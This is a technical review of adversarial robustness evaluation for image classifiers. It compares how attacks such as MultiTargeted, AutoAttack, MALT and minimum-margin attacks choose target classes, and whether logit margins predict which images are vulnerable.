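If a target class is easier to reach when it resembles the original class, one explanation is that similar classes have similar logits, so the pairwise margin is small. This explanation is incomplete, because similar weight vectors also make the margin close more slowly.

A simplified last layer shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that every weight vector has length 1, that the logits have no added constants, and that an image's features have length 10 and point in exactly the same direction as the source class's weight vector. If φ is the angle between the weight vectors of the source and target classes, then:

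- the pairwise margin is 10(1 − cos φ);
- the speed at which it can close is √(2 − 2cos φ);
- the distance to the pairwise boundary is 10 sin(φ/2).

| Angle between the weight vectors | Pairwise margin | Speed | Distance in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° (similar classes) | 1.34 | 0.52 | 2.59 |
| 90° (dissimilar classes) | 10 | 1.41 | 7.07 |

The similar class is closer, as expected. The dissimilar class has a margin 7.5 times as large but is only 2.7 times as far away, so comparing margins overstates the difference in distance. The distances in pixels may differ again.

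Similar names also don't guarantee similar weight vectors. For each network, Filus and Cruz-Duarte ranked all 1,000 classes by how similar their weights were to those of the true class, on a scale where 0.001 is the closest wrong class and 1 is the farthest. When attacks targeted the class with the most similar name, the resulting labels had average ranks between 0.12 and 0.22. These averages include attacks that missed their target, but they suggest that the class with the most similar name is often not the one with the most similar weights.

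Even a perfect measure of class similarity would assign the same value to every image in a class, but the pairwise margin varies from image to image. A photograph of a dog beside a bicycle may have a smaller margin to "bicycle" than to another breed of dog. Filus and Cruz-Duarte avoid choosing targets from the network's predictions because objects in the background can affect the choice and make benchmarks harder to compare. An attacker with a single photograph, however, can use those objects to find an easier target.

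## Can the easiest target class be predicted before the attack is run?

An attacker who has the model can rank the wrong classes for a photograph by how easy they are likely to be to reach, before running the attack. Researchers who test defences also want this ranking. They count any change of label as a success, but an attack has the best chance of causing one within the perturbation budget if it targets the class that requires the smallest change to the image.

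### Why one target at a time can work better

An untargeted attack can use its whole budget moving toward a class it will never reach. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a linear classifier that has three classes and one input value. Suppose the attacker can add any number s between −1 and 1 to the input, and the logits are 1 for the source class A, 0.8s for B and −1.2s for C. B's logit never exceeds 0.8, so B can't overtake A, but C does when s is below about −0.83.

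An attack on the margin loss raises whichever wrong logit is currently higher. If the random start is above 0, B's logit is higher, so the attack moves to s = 1 and fails. If the start is below 0, the attack moves to s = −1 and succeeds. Each random start has a 50% chance of success, so at least one of two starts succeeds 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time.

Gowal and colleagues propose MultiTargeted, an attack that gives each restart its own wrong class t and maximises z_t − z_y. With one restart for B and one for C, it always succeeds, because the run for C moves to −1 from any starting point. In a harder version of the example, two ordinary restarts succeed only 25% of the time, so a single random start succeeds about 13% of the time.

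In a test on a million linear classifiers with randomly drawn weights and constants, ordinary PGD with three classes and two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. It never failed when both wrong classes could overtake the source class, but it succeeded only 92.39% of the time when just one could. These figures imply that about half of the vulnerable inputs had only one such class. Ordinary PGD also did worse as the number of these classes fell, which is a problem for testing defences because a good defence leaves few wrong classes that can overtake the source class.

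Gowal and colleagues prove that on a linear classifier, MultiTargeted always finds the best attack if it has a restart for every wrong class and the set of permitted images is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. L2 and L-infinity budgets both satisfy this. The proof depends on swapping the order of two maximisations:

max over δ of [max over t of (z_t − z_y)] = max over t of [max over δ of (z_t − z_y)]

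An attack on the margin loss works on the left-hand side. The largest of several linear functions is convex, so it can increase toward several edges of the permitted set, and the edge a gradient attack reaches depends on where it starts. MultiTargeted works on the right-hand side, where each inner problem has a single linear function. Any local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is also the global maximum, so the best of the results is the true maximum. The attack BETA, which also searches separately for each wrong class, relies on the same exchange.

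For deep networks, the guarantee holds only if the network is linear throughout the perturbation budget. Gowal and colleagues also argue that it's enough for the logits the attacker can produce to form a convex set, but this isn't sufficient by itself, because the attack changes the logits only indirectly, through the pixels. With two classes and one pixel, the gap between the logits could rise, fall and rise again as the pixel changes. The gap's values would still form an unbroken interval, which is convex, but gradient steps could stop at the lower peak. The paper's appendix gives examples with a non-convex set of permitted images, where either method can be more likely to succeed.

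The experiments fit this picture. The table shows robust accuracy after equal numbers of gradient steps, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Adversarially trained model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard method | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (a variant) | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, standard method | 88.21% | 88.43% |

MultiTargeted did slightly worse on MNIST. To measure how linear the models were, the researchers computed the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points around test images and checked whether these gradients lay mostly along a few directions. The CIFAR-10 models were nearly linear by this measure, but the MNIST model was not. MultiTargeted worked better on a smaller, more linear MNIST model.

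Choosing the wrong attack can also change which defence looks best. Under ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with extra denoising layers looked more robust than the same network without them, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equally robust. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra layers reduced the number of reachable wrong classes, which makes random restarts less likely to find one.

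### AutoAttack's nine targets

Attacking every wrong class is slow on a dataset like ImageNet, so Gowal and colleagues suggest attacking only the classes with the highest logits. Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's 2020 ensemble, do this. The last column shows how many passes through the network Melamed and colleagues counted, to calculate either logits or a gradient, for an image that resists all four attacks.

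| Part | What it looks for | Length | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any error within the budget | 100 steps | 200 |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | An error, aiming at nine classes in turn | 9 × 100 steps | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that causes an error, aiming at nine classes in turn | 9 × 100 steps | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | Any error within the budget, without gradients | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

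AutoAttack's nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. A CIFAR-10 image has only nine wrong classes, so AutoAttack targets them all, and a better ranking could save time but couldn't add a target. On CIFAR-100 it skips 90 of the 99 wrong classes, and on ImageNet it skips 990 of the 999.

Croce and Hein chose targeted versions partly because they need less computation. FAB (the fast adaptive boundary attack) repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat, and its untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every step. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the source and target classes, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of classes.

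The targeted versions were also stronger on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. Targeted Auto-PGD left a lower robust accuracy than untargeted Auto-PGD in 35 of 36 comparisons, mostly by one to four percentage points and once by 12.5. Targeted FAB left a lower robust accuracy than untargeted FAB in 29 of 32. The targeted attacks had somewhat of an advantage because they had nine runs per image, while the untargeted ones had five. On MNIST the untargeted versions were usually stronger, as in Gowal and colleagues' experiments.

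### MALT ranks classes by estimated distance

The class with the highest wrong logit may not be the closest, as in the four-class example, where the runner-up was the farthest of all. Melamed and colleagues (2024) replace AutoAttack's ranking with one that uses the linear distance formula. Their method, MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting), works as follows:

1. Calculate the logits of the unaltered image and keep the 100 wrong classes with the highest ones as candidates.
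2. For each candidate j, calculate the gradients of z_y and z_j and the score |z_y − z_j| / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖.
3. Sort the candidates by score, smallest first, and keep the first nine.
4. Run Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss for 100 steps against each of the nine in turn, stopping at the first error.

DeepFool and FAB use the same ratio but calculate it again at every step, whereas MALT calculates it once, at the start.

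The absolute value in step 2 is necessary. Melamed and colleagues' motivating lemma has z_j − z_y in the numerator, which is negative for every wrong class, and selects the class with the smallest value. In the four-class example, the values would be −2.5 for B, −1 for C and −2.12 for D, so the lemma would select B, the farthest class. The lemma also omits the constants b_k, without which every gap in that example would be zero. The accompanying text describes the best target as the one with the smallest ratio of distance to speed, so both errors are only in the notation.

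The ranking also relies on a lemma about L2 distance, but the experiments use L-infinity budgets, for which the formula uses the L1 norm of the gradient difference. The two norms can rank classes differently. Suppose two classes have the same gap and their gradient differences are (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The first class is closer in L2 distance because its gradient difference has the larger L2 norm (3 compared with 2.24), but the second is closer in L-infinity distance because its gradient difference has the larger L1 norm (5 compared with 3). Ranking by the L1 norm might therefore suit these experiments better.

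For an image that resists every attack, MALT needs 1,900 passes (100 for the ranking gradients and 1,800 for the nine attacks), while AutoAttack needs 9,727. The table shows the results on five adversarially trained ImageNet models with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The test set has 5,000 images, so a difference of 0.02 percentage points is one image.

| Model | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, MALT | Extra images fooled | Speed-up |
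|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.9 |
| Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.0 |

MALT fooled the models on every image that AutoAttack did, plus these few. In two of the new cases, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits, which are outside the nine classes that AutoAttack targets. On four CIFAR-100 models, MALT found up to seven more errors among 10,000 images and ran 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast as AutoAttack. The speed-up was smaller there because AutoAttack succeeded early on more images and could skip its later parts for them. For CIFAR-100, the researchers also took the best of five MALT runs, though they counted only extra successes on targets that AutoAttack would have ignored.

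### Where the speed comes from

Nearly all of MALT's speed comes from leaving out three of AutoAttack's four parts. The part it keeps, targeted Auto-PGD, takes 1,800 passes with either ranking, and MALT's ranking adds 100 more. In Croce and Hein's own tests, targeted Auto-PGD alone was already close to the full ensemble. It left a robust accuracy of 27.7% on an ImageNet model, compared with 27.6% for all four parts. On two CIFAR-100 models, it left 28.48% and 18.98%, compared with 28.42% and 18.95%. Dropping the other three parts would therefore have lost only a few images even with the old ranking, and with MALT's ranking it lost none on the models tested.

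The choice of attack affected robust accuracy more than the ranking of target classes did. When Melamed and colleagues kept MALT's targets on Swin-L but attacked them with FAB, robust accuracy rose from 59.84% to 60.64%. This 0.80-point increase is 13 times the difference between MALT and AutoAttack.

MALT still relies heavily on the logits, which select its 100 candidate classes. Scoring all of ImageNet's wrong classes on Swin-L more than doubled the number of gradient calculations but left the accuracy at 59.84%. Even if the easiest target for some images was outside the top 100, finding it did not change the result.

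The researchers also counted how often each position in the rankings led to success. Successes were more concentrated on the first target with MALT's ranking than with ranking by logits. This is the most direct evidence that MALT's score predicts easy targets, but it only covers success within one budget. The attack can succeed on the first-ranked class even when another class is closer. Testing whether MALT finds the nearest class would require estimating the targeted distance to many classes for each image.

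### How linear does the network have to be?

MALT relies on the first-order estimate, but ranking classes requires less accuracy than estimating distances. If all the gaps close 20% faster than expected, the estimated distances are all too large by the same factor, so the order of the classes is still correct.

A short calculation shows how much change a ranking can tolerate. Suppose that within the relevant region, the gradient of each pairwise margin changes by at most a fraction α of its length. The margin then closes at no more than (1 + α) times the initial speed in any direction, and at no less than (1 − α) times that speed if the attacker follows the initial gradient. If e is the estimated L2 distance, the true distance to the pairwise boundary lies between e/(1 + α) and e/(1 − α). Class i is therefore certain to be closer than class j if

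e_j / e_i > (1 + α) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.2, the order of two classes is certain when one estimate is more than 1.5 times the other. Classes with closer estimates may be in the wrong order, which would matter little if both were among the nine targets.

Melamed and colleagues measured how much gradients change as an image is perturbed, using Swin-L for ImageNet and a CIFAR-100 network. They moved each test image to the edge of the L-infinity budget in 100 equal steps, once in a random direction and once along the gradient. The gradient hardly changed in random directions, but the small changes at each step along the gradient added up to a larger total.

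The total was nearly the same on the two datasets, although ImageNet images have 150,528 values and CIFAR-100 images have 3,072. The researchers take this as support for near-linearity in adversarial directions. But their formal definition requires the relative change to shrink toward zero as the number of values grows, and an equal change at two sizes doesn't show that. Two networks trained on different images are also a weak basis for any trend.

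The researchers' linear approximations worked well along other adversarial paths, but the logits were less linear for the image on which MALT succeeded only when it targeted the 52nd class. The researchers suspect that logits are generally less linear for hard images. If so, MALT's ranking is least reliable on hard images, where a good ranking would help most.

### How much could any ranking add?

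*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler attack that predates MALT. It ranks the wrong classes by their probability on the unaltered image, which gives the same order as ranking by logits. It then maximises the plain gap z_t − z_y using Auto-PGD's step-size schedule, and moves on to the next class only if the previous one fails. MM3 and MM5 try up to three and five targets with 20 steps per target, and MM+ tries up to nine with 100 steps per target.

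The table gives the robust accuracy of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks and the time each attack took.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.14% | 60 s | 26.45% | 60 s |
| MM3 | 46.69% | 126 s | 22.98% | 91 s |
| MM5 | 46.34% | 182 s | 22.72% | 137 s |
| MM+ | 46.11% | 1,421 s | 22.53% | 746 s |
| AutoAttack, DLR and FAB untargeted | 46.43% | 3,885 s | 23.07% | 2,187 s |
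| AutoAttack, DLR and FAB targeted | 46.12% | 5,970 s | 22.53% | 2,967 s |

Gao and colleagues describe their attack, MM3, as comparable to AutoAttack while taking 3% as long. That comparison uses a version of AutoAttack with untargeted DLR and FAB attacks, while Croce and Hein's published ensemble uses targeted ones. Compared with the targeted version, MM3 takes a similarly small fraction of the time but leaves accuracy about half a point higher than that version does on both datasets. MM+ matches the targeted version in a quarter of the time. MM+ uses the ordinary ranking by probability, which supports the view that most of MALT's speed came from dropping the other attacks rather than from the new ranking.

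The same paper compared attacking a few wrong classes with attacking all of them. On CIFAR-100, attacking the three most probable wrong classes produced 99.49% as many successes as attacking all 99, in 3.11% of the time, and attacking five produced 99.82% as many. With three classes, the figure was 99.13% on CIFAR-10 and 98.78% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A perfect ranking of CIFAR-100's classes could therefore have raised the success rate of a five-target attack by only about 0.14 points on this network. MALT's gains of up to 0.07 points on other CIFAR-100 networks are consistent with that limit. ImageNet may leave more room for improvement because it has ten times as many classes.

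The order of the classes can also change once an attack begins. To test this, Gao and colleagues ranked the classes on an image that PGD had already altered, then targeted the top three with a fixed step size.

| Images | Three targets, ranked on the original | Three targets, ranked after PGD | Nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.23% | 47.92% | 47.81% |
| SVHN | 52.45% | 51.97% | 51.84% |
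| CIFAR-100 | 23.92% | 23.57% | 23.51% |

The researchers call the improvement limited and recommend the original ranking, which needs no extra calculation. The gain was at most half a point, but it closed about three-quarters or more of the gap between attacking three targets and attacking nine. The altered image evidently contains information about easy targets that the original lacks, but producing it requires a 20-step PGD run, which takes about as much computation as attacking one more class.

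### Choosing a target during a black-box attack

A black-box attacker can't calculate MALT's score without estimating gradients, but can still rank classes by probability if the model returns them. The method in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (May 2026), which fixes a target partway through an untargeted attack, needs only this ranking to choose it. The researchers tested it on 100 ImageNet images with five ordinary classifiers, an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and three attacks that use probabilities:

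- SimBA tries small patterns one at a time and keeps those that lower the source class's probability.
- Square Attack ran with cross-entropy in place of its usual margin loss.
- Bandits estimates the gradient from queries.

Each combination was run untargeted, with the new method, and with an "oracle" target (the class the untargeted run ended up in), for a total of 4,500 runs. The table shows the share of images on which the attack changed the label.

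| Model | Attack | Untargeted | Opportunistic target | Oracle target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SimBA | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack, cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 95% |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| ViT-B/16 | SimBA | 46% | 52% | 51% |
| VGG-16 | SimBA | 84% | 85% | 89% |
| VGG-16 | Bandits | 49% | 41% | 43% |

These gains are far larger than MALT's because the baseline attacks were weaker. SimBA and Square Attack with cross-entropy minimize only the source class's probability, so their steps can favor different wrong classes unless the target is fixed. Square Attack's usual margin loss already follows the strongest wrong class, and the method did not improve it. In tests on ResNet-50 with up to 15,000 steps, Square Attack with the margin loss succeeded on 98.7% of images with or without the method, while its success rate with cross-entropy rose from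 85% to 98%.

Any fixed target would keep the steps consistent, but a badly chosen one made the attacks succeed much less often than having no target. With a random wrong class as the target, SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 43% to 14% and Square Attack's from 81% to 53%. Most of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes are too far away for an attack with a limited number of queries to reach.

The runner-up class on the unaltered image was nearly as good a target as one chosen during the attack. On ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded 79% of the time with the runner-up and 80% with the full method, while Square Attack succeeded 96% of the time with either. Running Square Attack untargeted for five steps before choosing the target raised its rate to 99%. SimBA always ended up targeting the original runner-up, because its small changes leave the ranking intact. Square Attack did so in 64% of runs, because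 its random squares disturb the ranking more. As in Gao and colleagues' test, a slightly altered image can provide a better target, although the improvement here was small.

Choosing the target after any number of steps between 5 and 500 gave statistically indistinguishable results. The method picked the same class as the oracle in roughly 35% to 75% of runs with SimBA and Square Attack, but it didn't need to, evidently because several classes were close enough to serve as targets. The oracle target isn't necessarily the nearest class, and *Opportunistic Target Selection* leaves open whether a target chosen by geometry would shorten the search.

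On two adversarially trained ImageNet models, choosing a target made no significant difference. On the larger one, 21 or 22 of the 50 images resisted the attack whether it was untargeted, opportunistic or aimed at the oracle class. The attack succeeded on most of the others within 100 steps, so only nine or ten images were vulnerable but hard enough for a target to help. With so few, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

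### Other ways to spend the same budget

*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, still ranks them by AutoAttack. The paper presents a method intended to improve on AutoAttack by choosing attacks instead of classes. The method starts with a pool of attacks that search for the smallest successful change, then repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per query. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries because running them longer rarely makes the changes they find smaller.

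The researchers tested the resulting combinations on 13 defences they had not used to build them. They judged each attack by how close its curve of robust accuracy against budget came to the best result from the whole pool. Under the L2 norm, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 defences with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under the L-infinity norm, which MALT's experiments used, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10.

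*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* reports a larger saving than MALT's. Across 105 robust models, its attack succeeded more often than AutoAttack and cut the time for forward passes by a factor of 38.3 and the time for backward passes, which calculate gradients, by a factor of 15.9. MALT's worst-case counts of forward and backward passes are lower than AutoAttack's by factors of 8.7 and 1.9. The researchers credit their attack's effectiveness to relaxing a constraint, so large savings are possible without a better prediction of the easiest class.

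## Do score margins show which images are vulnerable?

The scores that help an attacker pick an easy target class might also show which images are easy to attack. If a classifier gives "stop" 4.0 and "yield" 2.5 on one photo, but 4.0 and 3.9 on another, the second photo looks easier to push across the decision boundary. The hypothesis is that images with small logit margins also have small input margins. If it holds, we could find the vulnerable images with one forward pass each, without attacking any of them.

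### A claim about order, not size

Rescaling a model's logits changes every logit margin without moving the decision boundaries, so a margin of 2 has no fixed meaning. Ngnawé and colleagues looked at images vulnerable to an L-infinity change of 8/255 and, for most of their CIFAR-10 models, reported the logit margin that 95% of these images fall below. This threshold ranged from 1.20 to 11.04, and the two extremes came from networks with the same architecture but different training. An image with a margin of 5 would look safe on the network with the lower threshold and vulnerable on the other.

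The hypothesis can therefore only be about how one model's margins rank its images. Even this ranking doesn't follow from the boundaries. Multiplying each image's logits by a different positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, and therefore every input margin, but it can put the logit margins in any order. The random scaling defence of Dashtbani and colleagues has this effect because it draws a new multiplier for each query. If two images have margins of 2 and 4, their order reverses whenever the first multiplier is more than twice the second. Researchers therefore have to measure whether logit margins rank images correctly for each model, since this depends on how training has set the scores.

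### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if its two margins put every pair of images in the same order:

d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂)

where d is the input margin and m is the logit margin. An image is vulnerable at budget ε if d(x) ≤ ε. The researchers prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε, some threshold λ on the logit margin separates the vulnerable images from the others without error.

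To prove that consistency is enough, take any finite set of images and let λ be the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin. Every other vulnerable image has an input margin no larger than that image's, so by consistency its logit margin is at most λ. Every image that isn't vulnerable has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ.

To prove that consistency is necessary, suppose the two margins rank two images in opposite orders. Image 1 has an input margin of 0.3 and a logit margin of 1, while image 2 has an input margin of 0.1 and a logit margin of 2. At a budget of 0.1, only image 2 is vulnerable, but any logit-margin threshold high enough to flag it also flags image 1. The same argument works for any such pair. The one exception is that two images with equal input margins and different logit margins violate the definition of consistency, but a threshold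 can still work for them.

No real network is perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measure how consistent each one is with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. This is the share of image pairs that the two margins rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.75 means that the two margins rank 87.5% of pairs in the same order.

### How FAB estimates the input margin

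To measure τ, the researchers needed an input margin for every test image. They estimated it with FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. FAB works like DeepFool but keeps pulling the search back toward the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* gives these steps:

1. Choose the wrong class whose boundary is nearest by the linear distance formula.
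2. On the linear estimate of that class's boundary, find the point nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, or slightly past it. The second point gets more weight when the current image is farther from the boundary, up to a cap.
4. If the label has changed, save the image if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original.
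5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then refine the best result with a short search along the line to the original.

FAB can also restart from random points near the image, which helps when the boundary curves. In the earlier example with the gap 1 − x₂ − x₁², DeepFool stops at (0, 1), a distance of 1 from the image, although the nearest boundary points are 0.87 away. FAB's first run also ends at (0, 1), because the gradient has no x₁ component along that path. If FAB restarts from (0.4, 0.3) with a cap of 0.1 on the weight, its first step reaches a point with a changed label at a distance of 0.91, and its second step reaches one at 0.87.

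Rescaling the logits doesn't change the image FAB returns, because the logit gap and the gradients scale by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. This makes FAB useful for testing margin consistency. An untargeted attack on cross-entropy can stall on images with very large logit margins because its gradient vanishes there. It would then overestimate their input margins and make logit and input margins seem to agree more than they do.

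Ngnawé and colleagues ran untargeted FAB with no limit on the size of the change, so it would reach a boundary from each of the 10,000 test images. To check the resulting margin estimates, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated input margin above 8/255, then compared it with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. The estimates are still upper bounds on the true margins, and the check covers only changes of up to 8/255.

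### Results on robust models

The researchers tested 19 CIFAR-10 models and 13 CIFAR-100 models, all trained to resist attacks. The table shows six of them under the paper's labels, with detection scores for an attack budget of 8/255. AUROC is the chance that a random vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a random robust one, so random guessing would score 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of robust images whose margins fall below a threshold set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

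| Model | Images | Kendall τ | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA11 | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 98.0% | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| AD10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 97.9% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| MD0 (standard adversarial training) | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| CU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 96.9% | 17.9% | 67.7% |
| XU80 | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| DI0 | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 41.4% |

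Apart from XU80 and DI0, τ ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.74 to 0.85 on CIFAR-100, though the paper's text gives 0.86 as the maximum. AUROC was at least about 93% on all 30 of these models. The false-alarm rate ranged from 12% to 33%, so the score can help choose images for a closer check, but it can't establish that any single image is safe.

The results also held for other norms and larger images. On ten CIFAR-10 models trained for L2 robustness, τ ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. On five ImageNet models, tested with 1,000 images, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.78.

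A consistent model also takes less computation to evaluate. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a random sample of 500 test images and found the logit margin that best separated vulnerable from robust ones. They then estimated robust accuracy by counting how many of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified with a larger margin. The estimates were accurate for the consistent models. On most CIFAR-10 models, the average error was below two percentage points with as few as 300 attacked images.

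### Later uses of the score

*Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to microscope slides of lung tumours. Its classifier combines many small patches of a slide into one prediction of the tumour's subtype. The method uses the slide's logit margin to find brittle decisions and gives slides with small margins more weight in training.

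The study reports Kendall correlations of 0.88 on training data and 0.64 on validation data as support for margin consistency. However, these figures compare the logit margin with the distance to the boundary in feature space, not in pixels. The last layer determines both quantities, since the feature-space distance is the logit margin divided by the distance between two weight vectors. The study reports no distances to the boundary in pixels from attacks, so it uses margin consistency without testing whether it holds on tumour slides.

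Logit margins can also help choose which images to attack during adversarial training. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a 2025 method that ranks training images by margin, and alternatives that rank them by loss or by the spread of the predicted probabilities. A ranking that works on a finished robust model might not work on one still being trained, because the scale and order of the margins can change during training.

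### Why the ranking works

The linear distance formula implies that logit margins would rank images correctly if they shrank at the same speed for every image. An image with a margin of 2 and a speed of 10 is about 0.2 from the boundary, while one with a margin of 3 and a speed of 30 is 0.1 away, so the margins put them in the wrong order. A high τ suggests that speeds vary less between images than margins do.

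Part of the speed comes from the last layer, where the weight vectors of some pairs of classes are farther apart than those of others. Ngnawé and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each gap by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. The correction changed τ by at most 0.04, so the last layer isn't the main source of error, even on DI0 and XU80.

The rest comes from the earlier layers, which turn pixels into features. The researchers suggest that in consistent models, these layers stretch distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in the direction of the nearest boundary. As support, they measured the distance between each image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example, and found that it correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. This fits the explanation but doesn't show why training would produce such even stretching.

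Logit margins can rank images incorrectly by vulnerability even when there is a limit on how fast the logits can change. Suppose a network's logit margin can never fall by more than 10 per unit of image change, which is a form of Lipschitz bound. An image with a logit margin of 0.9 must then be at least 0.09 from the boundary, and one with a margin of 0.4 must be at least 0.04 away. But the first could be 0.1 away and the second 0.5 away without breaking the bound, so the image with the larger margin would be closer to the boundary. The bound guarantees that an image with a large margin is at least a certain distance from the boundary, but an image with a small margin may also be far away if its margin shrinks very slowly.

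Ranking images reliably by logit margin also requires a minimum rate at which the gap closes. If every image's gap closes at a rate between ℓ and L on the way to its nearest boundary, an image with logit margin m has an input margin between m/L and m/ℓ. One image is then certain to be farther from its boundary than another if its logit margin is more than L/ℓ times as large. For example, if the rates are between 5 and 10, an image with a logit margin of 2.1 is always farther from its boundary than one with a logit margin of 1.

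### Two exceptions and a learned substitute

DI0, by Ding and colleagues, and XU80 both come from methods that try to enlarge input margins directly. XU80 had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models despite its low consistency. On some images, such a method could increase the image's distance to the decision boundary by slowing the rate at which the gap between the top two logits closes, rather than by widening that gap. The logit margin would miss this improvement.

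Two models are too few to conclude that the training method is at fault, though. Ngnawé and colleagues also tested a model that Ding and colleagues trained for L2 robustness. Its τ of 0.66 was the lowest of the ten L2 models, but its AUROC was 95.9%, which suggests that training for input margins doesn't always break the ranking.

For the two exceptions, the researchers trained a small separate network with five layers to predict a "pseudo-margin" from an image's features, minimising the squared error. They estimated the input margins of 5,000 training images by attacking them, then used 4,000 to train the network and 1,000 to validate it.

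| Model | Score | Kendall τ | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| DI0 | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| XU80 | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

The features therefore contain information about distance that the gap between the top two logits lacks. But the substitute is less accurate than the plain logit margin on most of the other models. It also requires thousands of attacks before anyone can use it, and a defender would first have to measure τ to know whether a model needs it.

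### Ordinary models

These results have little bearing on models without adversarial training, because nearly all of their images are vulnerable at the usual budgets. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.1% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 66.5% at a budget of 1/255, 3.7% at 3/255 and 0.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, a detector that flagged every image would be right more than 99% of the time. Ranking images by margin could still be useful at 1/255, where the attack fails on many images, but Ngnawé and colleagues tested only robust models.

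There is better evidence on ordinary models for small changes that nobody designed as attacks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, rotated images by two degrees, brightened them, raised their contrast, added noise, blurred them and compressed them. They started from a simple fact: if another class overtakes the predicted one, the two logits must together have moved by at least the logit margin. If Δ is the list of changes to the logits, this gives

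m(x) ≤ |Δ_y| + |Δ_j| ≤ √2‖Δ‖₂

where y is the predicted class and j the class that overtakes it. An image whose logits move by an L2 length of 1 can therefore change its label only if its margin is at most 1.41.

On convolutional networks, the mild changes moved the logits about as far on images with large margins as on those with small ones, so most of the images that changed label had small margins. An attacker, however, looks for the direction that closes the logit gap fastest, and that speed could still vary a lot between images with the same margin.

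Kalita and Singh used the inequality to identify images that are unlikely to change label. They measured how far these six operations moved the logits of 1,000 unlabelled images and set a margin threshold large enough to cover the movement in about 95% of them. Across 84 runs, an average of 23.2% of new images had margins above the threshold, and only 0.02% of all images exceeded it and changed label. The threshold was often too strict to be useful. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of images exceeded it.

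### When the attacker changes the margin

A system that checks logit margins would measure the margin of an image the attacker has already altered, and that margin may be misleading. Ngnawé and colleagues found that, on every model they list, at least 99% of the altered images FAB produced while estimating distances had logit margins below the detection threshold, so the system would flag them. This is expected, because FAB looks for the smallest change and leaves the image right next to the boundary.

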